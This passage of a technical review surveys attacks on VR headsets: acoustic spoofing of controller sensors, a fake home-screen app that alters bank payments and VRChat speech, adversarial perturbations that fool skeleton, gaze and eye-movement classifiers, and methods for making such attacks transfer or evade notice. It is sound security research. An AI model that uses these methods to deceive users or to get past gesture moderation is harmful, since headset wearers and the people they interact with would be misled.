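where $C$ is the average squared innovation over recent updates. If the IMU and camera agree, $C$ is small, so $Q$ and eventually $K$ fall. But adaptation can also have the opposite effect. *Covariance Matching based robust Adaptive Cubature Kalman Filter* (2021) uses innovations to recalculate $R$. Small innovations would then lower $R$ and raise the gain, making the filter trust the camera more. Jiang and colleagues cite only a general tutorial for the PICO filter and don't show that it adapts, or how.

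Even with a suitable adaptive filter, the error that could go unnoticed would be small. To avoid detection at every update, the errors in position and acceleration must both return to zero each time. A wave with peak acceleration $a$ and frequency $f$ can then move the position by at most $2a/(2\pi f)^2$ between updates. At 30 Hz, with a peak as strong as gravity, this is about half a millimetre. A larger displacement would differ from the camera measurement, which would increase $C$ and raise the gain again.

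The timing would also be hard to achieve, because the attacker can't see when the camera takes its images. At ultrasonic frequencies, an error of one part in 10,000 in the IMU's sampling rate changes the recorded frequency by 2 Hz or more, so the wave would quickly drift out of step with the camera. Jiang and colleagues also report using tones on the controller that don't meet the condition they set themselves. At the sampling rates they state, the most effective tone would slip by five cycles a second relative to the camera.

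Something else probably caused the large displacement. The camera may have lost sight of the controller during the fast movement. Without correction, a steady false acceleration of 5 m/s² moves the estimated position by 0.625 m in half a second. Or the tracker may have discarded the camera's correct position because it was too far from the false prediction, as many trackers do to guard against bad detections. A tone that the IMU recorded as a very slow wave would make either failure worse. Jiang and colleagues didn't test these explanations, and a log of the camera's corrections during an attack would help to choose between them. The robot trials are still evidence that the attack worked, but they don't support the explanation given for it.

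### Strong attacks and unnoticed ones

People tend to trust their eyes over their sense of where their hand is, so a displaced virtual hand can go unnoticed. Jiang and colleagues tested how large the displacement could get before people noticed. They asked ten people with VR experience to wear a Quest 2 headset, walk around a virtual room and wave their controllers while software gradually moved their virtual hands away from their real ones. Only two of the ten reported a problem while the displacement was below 0.09 m.

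Jiang and colleagues conclude that an attacker can avoid detection by staying below 0.09 m. But they tested only ten participants, so the true share who would notice could be as high as about 56%. As in the test of slowed virtual walking, the instructions may have made participants more alert, but the gradual change was harder to notice than a sudden jump.

The two distances aren't directly comparable. The 0.09 m is the offset that software on a Quest 2 added between the wearer's real hand and the virtual hand they saw. The 0.626 m is the average displacement of a robot's tip when sound acted on a PICO controller. If the robot copied the controller's movement one to one, that displacement was about seven times the offset that eight of the ten people failed to notice. The robot trials show a strong effect, and the hand test suggests that a weak one may go unnoticed, but neither shows a strong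 attack that goes unnoticed.

Jiang and colleagues found a tone that moved the PICO controller's position by about 0.09 m, and designed a signal that approaches this tone gradually over one second. They don't report whether people noticed the resulting displacement. Participants in the physical trials had to wear earmuffs for safety, so the researchers couldn't tell from those trials whether people would hear the attack.

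The harm from a small displacement depends on the task. Nine centimetres would be a serious error in remote surgery, an example Jiang and colleagues give, but a surgeon watching the instrument on a screen could steer it back, much as people correct a mouse pointer that starts in the wrong place. A sudden swerve near something fragile would be more dangerous because it would leave no time to react.

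On a social platform, onlookers are the most likely to be misled because they see only the avatar. The wearer can compare the avatar's hand with what they feel in their own arm. Onlookers could easily mistake a large false movement for a real gesture, even if the wearer noticed it immediately, though no published study appears to have tested this. An attacker would have difficulty choosing the gesture, since the reported attacks moved the hand roughly along one direction and could not control the fingers.

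### An attacker with software on the headset

An attacker who can run software on the headset can change what people see without disturbing a sensor. Yang, Li and colleagues built such an attack for Meta Quest headsets (*Inception Attacks*, 2024). Their malicious app imitates the headset's home screen and the apps that open from it. When the user leaves a real app, they arrive in the imitation instead of the real home screen, and the malicious app can record or change whatever they do there.

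The attack requires developer mode, a setting that allows apps from outside the official store, but not physical access or full control of the operating system. The user must also grant a connection request or install a disguised app. Yang and colleagues argue that many users have reason to turn developer mode on. They also considered a version for headsets with developer mode off, but the user could always exit it by pressing the controller's home button.

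The imitation web browser changed the bank balance shown on the screen to $10. It also changed a $1 payment to $5 while still showing $1 on the confirmation page. The encrypted connection to the bank offered no protection because the imitation browser was one end of that connection.

They also built an imitation of VRChat, a social app in which people meet as avatars. A second headset, controlled by the attacker, joined the real VRChat with the victim's account. The attacker could then pass on each person's speech or replace it with a recording. In their example, Alice asks whether Madison wants to meet on Friday. Madison says yes, but Alice hears no. Madison then hears Alice end the relationship, which Alice never did. To save bandwidth, the attacker used movements prepared in advance to animate the other person's avatar for the victim. Someone wearing the second headset acted out the victim's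 movements for the other person.

The main user study involved 27 people, eight of whom had never used VR. Each tried some apps on a Quest Pro, then opened the browser and filled in a form that asked for their institutional ID. They then repeated the process with an imitation home screen and browser. Everyone entered their ID again, and only one person, who used VR daily, voiced suspicion before the researchers explained the attack. Afterwards, 14 participants recalled differences, such as a cursor of a different size, but all except the suspicious participant had attributed them to normal VR glitches.

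The study setting made this easier for the attacker. Participants had reason to trust the researchers, and they used the researchers' headset, so they couldn't compare it with their own setup. The suspicious participant said they would probably have investigated outside a study. The researchers also tested only whether people would give away an ID and didn't test whether they would notice a changed payment.

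In a second study, 12 people talked to a researcher in VRChat without knowing that the researcher's headset was under attack. The attacker passed on the first two questions live and replaced the next two with recordings of the same questions. Ten people suspected nothing. The other two were among the four participants who spoke to the researcher every day. One became suspicious after asking for clarification and getting no reply, and the other because a recorded response seemed too generic. These results suggest that short recordings can fool strangers. But the recordings asked the same questions the researcher would have asked, so the results don't show that an attacker could reverse the meaning of a conversation between partners.

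A sound attack gives far less control than this. It can push an arm sideways, while software can choose the avatar's movements and words. Its advantage is that the victim doesn't have to install anything or change a setting, and a scan for malicious apps wouldn't find it. It can also affect genuine apps that the imitation home screen can only open or copy. Even if a factory ran only approved software on its headsets, false controller readings could still reach a robot. But the attacker must be nearby, with equipment tuned to the victim's model of controller.

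Meta acknowledged the disclosure from Yang and colleagues, but Jiang and colleagues had received no reply from the vendors they contacted by the time they submitted their paper.

An attacker who controls the app can replace the avatar's whole movement, so a small adversarial perturbation is useful mainly against a server that checks for implausible motion. A small change to the input usually changes the avatar's visible pose only slightly, so the attacker gains little. However, a system that assigns the same movement a single label, such as a gesture, could output a completely different label after a change of a few millimetres.

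## Attacks on recognising gestures from joint movements

Most of the evidence on how to fool a gesture recogniser comes from recordings of whole-body actions, such as kicking or drinking. In these studies, the attacker edits the joint coordinates directly, without altering the camera images or sensors.

### How a graph network labels a movement

A recording of the 3D positions of 25 joints over 60 frames contains 25 × 3 × 60 = 4,500 numbers. A graph network receives these numbers together with a graph of how the joints are connected. The graph has one node for each joint in each frame, with edges between joints that share a bone and between nodes for the same joint in neighbouring frames. A network that received the numbers as a plain list would have to learn from examples that the wrist is attached to the elbow.

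The usual target of these attacks is ST-GCN, the spatial-temporal graph convolutional network. As Liu, Akhtar and Mian (2019), in *Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition*, describe it, each layer recalculates the numbers at joint $i$ from the numbers around it:

$$h_i^{\text{new}}=\sum_{j\in N(i)}\frac{W_{r(j)}\,h_j}{Z_{ij}}$$

Here $h_j$ is the set of numbers at joint $j$, $N(i)$ is the neighbourhood of joint $i$, $r(j)$ is the group that neighbour $j$ belongs to, and $W$ contains the learned weights for each group. Dividing by $Z_{ij}$, a count of neighbours, stops well-connected joints from getting larger values. The inputs to the first layer are the joint coordinates.

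Each layer combines numbers from joints one bone apart and from nine consecutive frames. After nine layers, the numbers for the left wrist depend on the right wrist, six bones away, and on at least 73 frames. The network then pools the numbers from all joints and frames into 256 numbers and calculates a probability for each action.

An attacker who has the network can compute how every coordinate in every frame affects its output probabilities, then apply FGSM or PGD as with an image. The result would fool the network, but the skeleton might stretch, bend backwards or twitch.

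### What the skeleton allows

Suppose the elbow is at (0, 0) and the wrist at (25, 0), in centimetres, and a gradient step moves the wrist sideways to (25, 3). The forearm is now $\sqrt{25^2+3^2}\approx 25.18$ cm long. To restore its length, the software moves the wrist straight towards the elbow, which multiplies both coordinates by 25/25.18. The wrist ends up at (24.82, 2.98), so more than 99% of the sideways movement remains.

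If the gradient step had moved the wrist to (28, 0) instead, the same correction would have returned it to (25, 0) and removed the whole attack. A fixed bone length therefore lets a joint swing around its neighbour but not move towards or away from it.

The correction has to start at the centre of the body and work outwards, because moving the elbow changes where the wrist can be. In Liu and colleagues' method, correcting one joint also shifts every joint further along the limb. They apply the correction after capping the size of the perturbation, so the total change to a hand or foot can slightly exceed the stated limit.

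Joint limits also restrict the possible changes. Moving the wrist from (25, 0) to (24.82, 2.98) turns the forearm by about 7°. A bent elbow can easily turn that far in either direction, but a straight one can't bend backwards.

The movement must also stay smooth. If the wrist jumps 3 cm in one frame and returns in the next, at 30 frames a second, the extra acceleration is 54 m/s², more than five times gravity, and anyone watching would see a twitch. A smooth 3 cm bump that lasts a second adds at most about 0.6 m/s². An attacker therefore needs to spread the change over many frames, which weakens the attack little because the network also looks at many frames.

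### Four attacks with full access to the network

Liu and colleagues presented their method, CIASA (Constrained Iterative Attack for Skeleton Actions), as the first attack on skeleton-based action recognition. Its loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,(L_{\text{smooth}} + L_{\text{adv}})$$

$L_{\text{pred}}$ is the cross-entropy for the label the attacker wants. It falls as the network gives that label a higher probability. $L_{\text{smooth}}$ penalises acceleration. $L_{\text{adv}}$ comes from a second network, trained to use the angles between bones to tell real postures from altered ones. After each step, the attack caps the change to each coordinate and restores the bone lengths.

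The attack was tested on ST-GCN with two datasets. NTU RGB+D (NTU below) has 56,880 recordings of 60 actions, made with a Kinect depth camera, and Kinetics has skeletons extracted from online videos. The goal was to make the network output the label to which it had originally assigned the lowest probability. With a budget of 0.012, the attack succeeded in 99.3% to 99.8% of cases, and with 0.004 in 78% to 89%.

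The physical size of these changes is unclear. Liu and colleagues describe a budget of 0.02 as a twentieth of the average skeleton's height, which would make 0.012 about 5 cm on an adult. But Kinect coordinates are normally in metres, in which case 0.012 is only 1.2 cm.

CIASA can also leave most of the body unchanged. In one example, changing only the legs made the recogniser label "cheer up" as "kicking" with 93% confidence. An onlooker would probably watch the arms during a cheer, so even a visible change to the legs might not raise suspicion.

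*Towards Understanding the Adversarial Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Action Recognition* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) replaced the corrections after each step with limits built into the optimisation. These limits typically allowed bone lengths to change by 1% to 3%, joint angles by 6° to 12° and speeds by up to 10%. Moving the wrist to (25, 3) would meet the first two limits without rescaling, since it stretches the forearm by 0.7% and turns it by 7°.

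To get any wrong label, the attack minimises

$$\max\Big(F_l(x')-\max_{k\neq l}F_k(x')+c,\;0\Big)$$

where $F_l$ is the score for the true label, $F_k$ is the score for another label, and $c$ is the margin by which a wrong label should win. The optimisation method, ADMM (alternating direction method of multipliers), gives each limit a price. It alters the movement to reduce the loss plus the cost of any violations, then raises the price of every limit that the movement still violates. The process settles after about 200 steps.

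On NTU this produced wrong labels in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the network and on an extra penalty for violations. The penalty had more effect on attacks that tried to force a chosen label. With HCN, a convolutional network, the strongest penalty cut their success rate from 100% to between 22% and 27%, although the average change in bone length fell only from about 3.6% to 2.2%. These attacks evidently relied heavily on small changes in bone length. But this depends on the network. On Kinetics, the same penalty hardly affected attacks on 2s-AGCN, a graph network that learns extra connections between joints and also uses bone directions.

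The next attack, SMART, uses neither a cap nor explicit limits. Wang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack*, combined a classification loss with a perceptual loss, which is meant to reflect what people notice:

$$L_p = 0.3\Big(0.6\,\|q-\hat q\|^2+0.4\,\|\ddot q-\hat{\ddot q}\|^2\Big)+0.7\,\|b(q)-b(\hat q)\|^2$$

Here $q$ is the original movement, $\hat q$ is the altered one, the double dots mark acceleration, and $b$ gives the bone lengths. CIASA penalises all acceleration, which can flatten a jump, whereas SMART penalises only differences from the original acceleration, so it can preserve the jump.

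Across five networks and three datasets, SMART made the networks output a wrong label in 93% to 100% of cases and a randomly chosen target label in 40% to 100%. Two of the datasets, HDM05 and MHAD, contain cleaner motion-capture recordings than the third, NTU.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether people could see the changes, with 41 participants across their studies. In side-by-side comparisons with the original, SMART's movements passed as unchanged about 82% of the time. On HDM05, they passed more often than CIASA's when the target was 2s-AGCN (81% to 49%) and equally often when it was ST-GCN (90% for both). Only 42% of SMART's movements passed when the target was HRNN, an older recurrent network.

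People also found SMART's movements more natural than those from an attack that only kept the joints close to their original positions, even though SMART generally moved the joints further from those positions. A limit in centimetres on how far joints may move is therefore a poor guide to what an onlooker would notice.

All these attacks can change every frame separately. Tanaka, Kera and Kawamoto (2021), in *Adversarial Bone Length Attack on Action Recognition*, gave the attacker far less freedom. Their attack changes only the bone lengths, and each bone keeps its new length throughout the recording. If bone $(i,j)$ has the scale factor $\beta_{ij}$, the new position of joint $j$ is

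$$\tilde q_j(t)=\beta_{ij}\,\big(q_j(t)-q_i(t)\big)+\tilde q_i(t)$$

PGD then adjusts about 30 scale factors instead of thousands of coordinates. In the forearm example, a 10% increase moves the wrist from (25, 0) to (27.5, 0). CIASA's correction removes this kind of shift.

With changes of up to 20%, the attack succeeded against ST-GCN just over 20% of the time on NTU and over 90% of the time on HDM05. HDM05 has only 2,337 recordings, and Tanaka and colleagues had trained ST-GCN on it without randomly rotating the skeletons. With changes limited to 10%, adding rotations during training lowered the success rate by about 20 percentage points. How they trained the network therefore explains much of the high success rate on HDM05.

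Changes to the legs worked best. When limited to 10%, they succeeded in 34% of cases, compared with 2% for the wrists and none for the hands. The head and hands, which most headsets track directly, were among the parts where the attack was least effective.

| Attack | Loss | Limits on the movement | Datasets | Any wrong label | Chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIASA (2019) | Cross-entropy, acceleration and posture penalties | Capped coordinates, fixed bone lengths | NTU, Kinetics | Not reported for the full method | 99.3–99.8% at a budget of 0.012 |
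| Constrained optimisation (2020) | Score margin or cross-entropy | Bone length, joint angle, speed | NTU, Kinetics | 92–100% on NTU | 22–100% for HCN on NTU |
| SMART (2021) | Cross-entropy plus perceptual loss | Penalties only | HDM05, MHAD, NTU | 93–100% | 40–100% |
| Bone length (2021) | Cross-entropy | One scale factor per bone | NTU, HDM05 | ST-GCN at a 20% limit: over 20% on NTU, over 90% on HDM05 | Not tested |

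The attacks can't be ranked by these percentages, because the budgets, networks and goals differ. Making a network choose the least likely of 60 labels is much harder than making it choose any wrong label.

### BASAR and its 100% success rate

Diao, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *BASAR*, introduced a black-box attack that needs only the recogniser's final label, without gradients or probabilities. The extended version, by Diao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack*, starts from a movement that the recogniser already gives a different label. To disguise a kick, for example, the attacker might start from a recording of someone drinking. The attack then brings this movement closer to the kick while keeping the wrong label:

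1. It takes a small random step near the boundary between the two labels.
2. It moves in a straight line towards the original kick, with a shorter step if the label changes back.
3. It converts the joint positions to angles and finds a nearby movement that respects the bone lengths and joint limits and has similar accelerations to the original.
4. If the corrected movement no longer has the wrong label, it backs off until the label returns, then starts another round.

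BASAR succeeded in 100% of cases on every network and dataset. This rate is a poor measure of the networks' robustness, because the attack starts from a movement that already has the wrong label and never accepts one that doesn't. How natural the final movement looks and how close it is to the original are more useful measures.

When the attacker would accept any wrong label, between 0.1% and 99.6% of the final movements on HDM05 respected the bone lengths and joint limits, depending on the network. On NTU, the range was 0.9% to 29%, and it fell below 3% for all three networks tested when the attacker chose the label. Diao and colleagues describe anatomically valid attacks as common, which is true of some networks on HDM05 but not of NTU. Kinect errors may explain part of the difference, since bone lengths already vary between frames in the original NTU recordings.

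The attack also needs many queries. On NTU it can run for 2,000 rounds, each checking the label at least three times, so a full run needs at least 6,000 queries for one movement. A person couldn't perform that many variations in front of a headset, but someone with a copy of the recogniser on their own computer could submit them as files.

### Transfer from one recogniser to another

If perturbations transferred well, an attacker could avoid these queries by computing them on a public network. In early work, Liu and colleagues reported that CIASA perturbations computed on ST-GCN changed 88% of 2s-AGCN's labels.

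Other early tests had less consistent results. SMART perturbations made on 2s-AGCN fooled three other networks about 98% of the time, but a fourth, MS-G3D, only 3%. Zheng and colleagues reported transfer rates of just 16% to 33%, and only 25% to 33% even when the target was another HCN, the same design as the source network.

In *TASAR*, Diao, Wu and colleagues (2024) retested several attacks under common conditions. Their benchmark, RobustBenchHAR, includes seven recognisers, ten attacks and three datasets, and gives every attack a budget of 0.01 and 200 steps. On NTU, CIASA perturbations made on ST-GCN fooled 2s-AGCN in only 3.4% of cases, compared with the 88% that Liu and colleagues had reported for the same pair.

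The earlier budget of 0.012 was only slightly larger, so it probably doesn't explain such a big drop. The benchmark converts all recordings to one format, and its main comparison counts any wrong label as a success, while the original CIASA test aimed for the least likely one. An attack that aims for an unlikely label may transfer better than one that barely crosses the nearest decision boundary. Nobody appears to have tested which difference matters most, but the original CIASA result doesn't hold in general.

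SMART's high figures are harder to judge because the benchmark's main comparison, in which it averaged only about 12%, doesn't repeat the three tests that had given 98%. The extended BASAR paper shows how much the source network matters. On NTU, SMART perturbations fooled MS-G3D 99% of the time when they came from HRNN and 3% when they came from 2s-AGCN. People noticed SMART's changes most often when HRNN was the target, so the HRNN perturbations may transfer well simply because they are larger.

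The plain iterative version of FGSM transferred better than both skeleton-specific attacks. Averaged over four source networks and two NTU datasets, its transfer rate was about 19%, compared with 12% for SMART and 11% for CIASA. Keeping the movement natural apparently reduces transfer somewhat.

Diao and colleagues blame poor transfer on sharp loss surfaces. When they shifted a skeleton network's weights slightly, its loss changed much more abruptly than an image classifier's. A perturbation tuned to one network may then depend on details that another network doesn't share. Their own attack, TASAR, tries to smooth these details out. It attaches a small extra network $g$ to the output of an already trained recogniser $f$:

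$$\text{scores}=g(f(x))+f(x)$$

The attacker trains three versions of $g$, adds random noise to the weights of each to make 20 variants, and combines the gradients of all 60. TASAR also accounts for how one frame leads to the next. If a joint's position in frame $t$ is roughly $A_t$ times its position in the previous frame plus a constant, the gradient for the earlier frame becomes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t-1}}+A_t\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t}$$

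so it includes the effect that moving the joint would have on the frame after.

TASAR's average transfer rate was 35.5%, compared with 27.4% for the best general-purpose attack in the comparison. Individual results ranged from 15% to 67%. This wide range suggests that the choice of source and target networks still matters a lot, although Diao and colleagues say their results contradict the common belief that transfer depends heavily on the source network. When the attack had to produce a specific label chosen by the attacker, the average rates were only 7% to 9%.

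It isn't clear which part of TASAR produces the gain. With ST-GCN as the source and 2s-AGCN as the target, plain iterative FGSM reached 12%. Adding one small network, with no noise, raised this to 39%, and the full set of 60 variants reached only 43%. The benefit of linking the frames is also uncertain. The figures for a test that supposedly left this part out are identical to the main results, so one of the two sets must be wrongly described.

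An attacker without access to the recogniser can therefore expect to succeed roughly one time in three on these datasets, and less than one time in ten when trying to force a chosen label. Mroczek and Kepski's 2026 attack, covered earlier, targets an action recogniser through the camera image instead.

### Who could change the joints

The tests with full access assume that an attacker can write exact coordinates into the recogniser's input. An app developer or server operator who can do this has little need for a small perturbation, because replacing the whole gesture is simpler.

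The headset's wearer has a better reason than a stranger to use an adversarial perturbation. Suppose a social platform automatically flags offensive gestures. A user who modified the app on their own headset could send a gesture that other people still recognise but the platform's recogniser doesn't. The perturbation would have to be small, because a large one would stop people recognising the gesture. The user could also test it on a public recogniser first. This case is hypothetical, but it fits the assumptions of the research much better than one in which a stranger changes someone else's menu commands.

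Zheng and colleagues consider a different attacker, who performs the altered movement in front of a camera. In their main example, someone kicks another person while a surveillance system classifies the kick as "drinking water". They limit bone lengths, angles and speeds partly so that a human could reproduce the movement. But a physically possible movement can still require too much precision to perform. People don't repeat a kick to within a centimetre at every joint in every frame, and Tanaka and colleagues call such coordination almost infeasible.

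In the closest test, Liu and colleagues used computer graphics instead of people to turn 240 skeleton sequences into realistic videos. They then extracted the skeletons again with a pose estimator and passed them to ST-GCN, whose accuracy was 53.3% on the original movements and 38.9% on the altered ones. Some of the attack's effect therefore survived conversion to video and back. However, the perturbations allowed much larger changes at the ankles and feet than at the hips, and the animated figures reproduced them without human error. Liu and colleagues also did not compare the perturbations with ordinary variations of the same size, so part of the loss in accuracy may have come from unusual movement in general.

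An adversarial movement performed by a person would have to fool the recogniser despite differences in timing, speed and posture. An attacker could optimise the movement over many simulated performances, as designers of printed adversarial patterns do over many viewing angles. It might be easier to try variations in front of the recogniser and keep any that it misclassifies.

Tanaka and colleagues argue that their bone-length attack is more realistic because it needs no special movement, only clothing that hides part of the body or a false extension to an arm. They didn't build either. Their best results also came from altering the legs and torso, which an arm extension wouldn't change.

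Acoustic attacks on a controller, like those by Jiang and colleagues, can't control each joint in each frame, so the success rates for skeleton attacks don't apply to them.

### Hand gestures and sensors other than cameras

None of the attacks in this section was tested on a headset's hand gestures. The NTU skeleton has 25 joints for the whole body, with only the centre of the hand, the tip of the hand and the thumb marked beyond each wrist, whereas Meta's layout has 26 keypoints for one hand. A recogniser trained on NTU can learn to recognise kicking and drinking, but it has almost no information about which finger is touching the thumb.

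The same constraints apply to fingers on a smaller scale. The last bone of a finger is about 2.5 cm long, a tenth of the forearm in the example, so a sideways shift of 3 mm turns it by the same 7°. A 1 cm shift, which is modest for a wrist, would turn it by 22°. An attack on hand tracking must therefore keep shifts to a few millimetres, and the tracker's own errors may be larger than that. These errors could help the attacker by making small changes look like normal noise, or they could mask the perturbation and weaken the attack.

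Some devices recognise gestures without locating joints. Electromyography (EMG) wristbands, such as the one Meta introduced with its Ray-Ban Display glasses in 2025, measure the small voltages that muscles produce when they contract. Radar sensors measure a hand's distance and speed from the radio waves it reflects. Wi-Fi sensing detects how a moving body changes the radio signal between a transmitter and a receiver.

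A perturbation of these signals doesn't have to respect bone lengths, because there is no skeleton to stretch. It has to look like a plausible muscle signal or reflection instead, and the way in is different for each sensor:

- **Muscle signals:** an outsider would have to get electrical interference into the electrodes. Many EMG devices measure the difference between pairs of electrodes, which cancels interference that reaches both equally. The wearer can change the signal much more easily by tensing other muscles.
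- **Radar:** a second transmitter could add a false echo, but its signal would have to match the radar's timing closely. A moving reflector is cruder and needs no timing.
- **Wi-Fi:** another person walking through the room already changes the signal. A transmitter could do so deliberately from the next room, because Wi-Fi passes through walls.

In the radio cases, the attacker usually can't tell exactly when a gesture will start, so the added signal would have to work at any moment, much like the universal patterns for camera images. It would also mix with reflections that change whenever someone moves. These expectations are based on how the sensors work. Each sensor would need its own physical tests, comparing the attack's success rate with a baseline of random interference of the same strength.

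## Eye tracking and facial animation

On a Vision Pro, a gaze error of little more than one degree can be enough to send a pinch to the wrong button.

### From an image of the eye to a button

Infrared cameras inside the headset film each eye from a few centimetres away. Some systems find the gaze direction by fitting an ellipse to the outline of the pupil. *CondSeg* (2024) trains a network to fit ellipses to the pupil and iris in images from VR headsets' eye-facing cameras. The position of the pupil then shows how far the eye has turned. The pupil lies about 10 mm from the centre of the eyeball's rotation, so a turn of one degree moves it by only 0.17 mm. Reflections of the infrared lights on the eye help the software distinguish a turning eye from a slipping headset, and a short calibration corrects for differences between people. Other systems use a network to estimate the gaze direction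 directly from the image.

The software then has to combine the two eyes. Chernysh, Shahriar and colleagues (2026), in *Eye Tracking Signal Quality Evaluation*, start the combined ray midway between the eyes and add the two directions, each a vector of length 1:

$$\mathbf g = \frac{\mathbf g_L+\mathbf g_R}{\|\mathbf g_L+\mathbf g_R\|}$$

The combined gaze lies halfway between the two eyes' directions, so a false shift of 2.5° in one eye moves it by 1.25°. Averaging may not protect a Quest Pro, because its left and right gaze directions differed by a nearly constant 3.06° in every participant, which suggests that the software doesn't measure the eyes independently.

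At a distance $d$, an angular error $\theta$ moves the gaze point by $d\tan\theta$. Apple advises developers to give each interactive element at least 60 points of space, which is about 2.5°, or 4.4 cm at a distance of 1 m. If a user looks at the centre of a button this size, the border with an adjacent button is $100\tan 1.25^\circ \approx 2.2$ cm away. An error between 1.25° and 3.75° towards the adjacent button therefore selects it, and a larger error moves the gaze point past it. These limits are the same at 2 m for buttons of the same angular size, because the button's width and the gaze point's movement both double.

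Ordinary tracking errors can use up much of this margin. Chernysh and colleagues tested 30 people with their heads on a chin rest and found median errors of 1.04° on the Quest Pro, 1.50° on the HTC Vive Pro Eye and 2.41° on the HTC Vive Focus Vision. An attacker needs to add only about 0.2° if the estimate is 1.04° off towards the neighbouring button, but about 2.3° if it is off by the same amount in the opposite direction. The same attack could therefore cause one person to press the wrong button and have no effect on another.

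Selection aids change these limits. In *Sticky and Magnetic*, Collins, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2026) added an invisible field of about 1.1° to targets on a Galaxy XR, and a pinch inside the field snapped to the target's centre. This corrects a small false shift, but a larger shift into a neighbouring target's field would snap to that target instead. The nine participants, all experienced with gaze and pinch, aimed less precisely when the field was on. Meta recommends similar invisible margins around small buttons, spaced so that the margins don't overlap.

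The same gaze direction also turns the avatar's eyes, where small errors matter less. If two avatars stand 1.5 m apart, an error of 1.25° moves one avatar's point of gaze by about 3 cm, which is still on the other's face. An error of 5° moves it by 13 cm, so the avatar seems to look past the other person. Larger errors occur without any attack. When Chernysh and colleagues asked people to close their eyes, the gaze reported by the Quest Pro moved by 9.74°, but the headset marked every sample as valid. An app that relies on the validity flag could accept a badly wrong direction.

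Several attacks on headsets violate the wearer's privacy by reading their gaze, without falsifying it or changing their button presses. *GAZEploit* (2024) worked out what people typed from the eyes of their avatars. Apple responded by hiding the Vision Pro's Persona while its wearer uses the virtual keyboard, according to *Apple Vision Pro: The good, the bad, the ugly* (2026). *EyeSpy* (2026) inferred gaze on a Varjo XR-4 from foveated rendering, which saves computing power by drawing full detail only where the wearer looks. *GAZEleak* (Heo, Lee and Kim, 2026) used video of the wearer's head, which turns slightly when the eyes move.

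### Steering a webcam's gaze estimate

In 2021, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Vulnerability of Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, presented what they believed was the first adversarial attack on gaze estimation. Their four networks estimate gaze from ordinary camera images of the face or eyes. The attack works like targeted PGD without random starting points. It changes the image $x$ in small steps to reduce the angle between the network's output $G(\tilde x)$ and a direction $t$ that the attacker has chosen:

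$$L=\arccos\frac{t\cdot G(\tilde x)}{\|t\|\,\|G(\tilde x)\|}$$

Each of the four targets was 45° up or down and 45° to one side, which puts it 60° from straight ahead. With full access to the network, a budget of 64 brightness levels out of 255 and 1,024 steps, the attack gave these results:

| Network | Input | Dataset | Average distance from the attacker's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Face | Whole face | MPIIFaceGaze | 0.60° |
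| Gaze-Net | One eye, greyscale | MPIIGaze | 0.64° |
| RT-GENE | Both eyes, greyscale | RT-GENE | 1.77° |
| CA-Net | Both eyes and face | MPIIFaceGaze | 36.5° |
| CA-Net | Both eyes and face | EYEDIAP | 37.4° |

A low figure means the attack succeeded. The budget of 64 levels is generous, at a quarter of the full brightness range. In a test on one person's images with a budget of 4, Full-Face came within 1.3° of the target, while Gaze-Net was still 49° away. Gaze-Net's input, a greyscale image of one eye, is the closest to what a headset camera records, so forcing a headset to report a distant gaze direction may also require large changes. But an attacker who wants to press a neighbouring button needs to shift the estimate by only a few degrees. Gaze-Net's estimate had already moved by about 10° at a budget of 4, since the true gaze was about 59° from the targets on average, and 10° is the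 width of four buttons.

The same reasoning casts doubt on the paper's conclusion that CA-Net is robust. Judging by the Full-Face results, the true gaze on MPIIFaceGaze was roughly 52° to 69° from the four targets. CA-Net's estimates ended 26° to 47° from the targets, so they probably moved by more than 20°. The attack failed to reach its targets but would still have caused the wrong button to be selected.

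Xu and colleagues also misled Full-Face without changing the eyes. When they altered only the skin and other areas outside the eyes, nose and mouth, the gaze estimate came within 1.05° of the target. A headset's near-eye camera captures much less of the face, so this attack is mostly unavailable there.

Xu and colleagues also tried a single round patch in a fixed place on the face. It brought Full-Face's gaze estimates to within 10.1° of the target on average, while a smoother patch left them 38.4° away. They tested the patches only digitally, on images of one person, and had used a tenth of those images to make the patches. A printed patch worn on the face would probably be less effective.

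### Changing images from near-eye cameras

No published adversarial attack appears to steer the gaze estimate of a commercial headset. The closest experiment on near-eye images is *Swap It Like Its Hot* (Narkar and David-John, 2024), which replaced the iris pattern in one person's eye images with another person's to fool an identity check, while trying to leave the gaze estimate unchanged. It used a head-worn eye tracker from Pupil Labs, not a VR headset.

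On recorded images, the average gaze error rose from 0.56° to 1.39°. This 0.83° increase is two-thirds of the 1.25° margin, even though the image changes weren't designed to shift the estimated gaze. In live use, the error rose from 1.91° to 3.56°, but the software also delivered about a ninth as many gaze samples, which disturbed the calibration. Much of the live error may therefore come from slow processing. *Trade-offs in Privacy-Preserving Eye Tracking through Iris Obfuscation* (2025) measures how similar iris changes affect gaze estimation in images from VR headsets.

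These cameras point inwards, so an outsider would have difficulty reaching them. The attacker would need to control the headset's software or something worn on or near the eye, such as a contact lens or a corrective lens insert. Heo and colleagues note that the Vision Pro also keeps its eye tracker closed to third-party software, so an ordinary app can't alter the images.

An app can change the brightness of the scene, however. In a second round of tests with a darker background, the Vive Pro Eye's error was 0.70° higher, while the Quest Pro's hardly changed. The dark round always came later in the session, so fatigue or a slipping headset could explain the difference. A malicious app would also gain little from changing the brightness in its own window, because it can move the buttons there instead.

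### Fooling software that interprets eye movements

Some software uses eye movements to infer what a person is doing. Hagestedt, Backes and Bulling (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Classifiers for Eye-based User Modelling*, attacked a classifier that predicts whether someone is reading a comic, a newspaper or a textbook. The data came from 20 people reading in VR. The software summarised each 45-second stretch in 54 numbers, such as the blink rate and the average duration of fixations (pauses when the eye rests on one spot).

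Hagestedt and colleagues mainly attacked a support vector machine, a classifier that separates categories with a boundary. They applied FGSM in small steps until a sample crossed the boundary or the change reached a limit. Accuracy fell from 89% to 24%, below the 33% expected from guessing. The same altered samples also reduced the accuracy of a random forest, which combines many decision trees and has no gradient for FGSM to use, from 86% to 43%. The attack therefore transferred fairly well between two very different kinds of classifier.

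Forcing a chosen label was easier in some directions than others. The support vector machine recognised none of the textbook samples when the attacker tried to disguise them as newspaper samples, but it still recognised 40% of the newspaper samples when the attacker tried the reverse.

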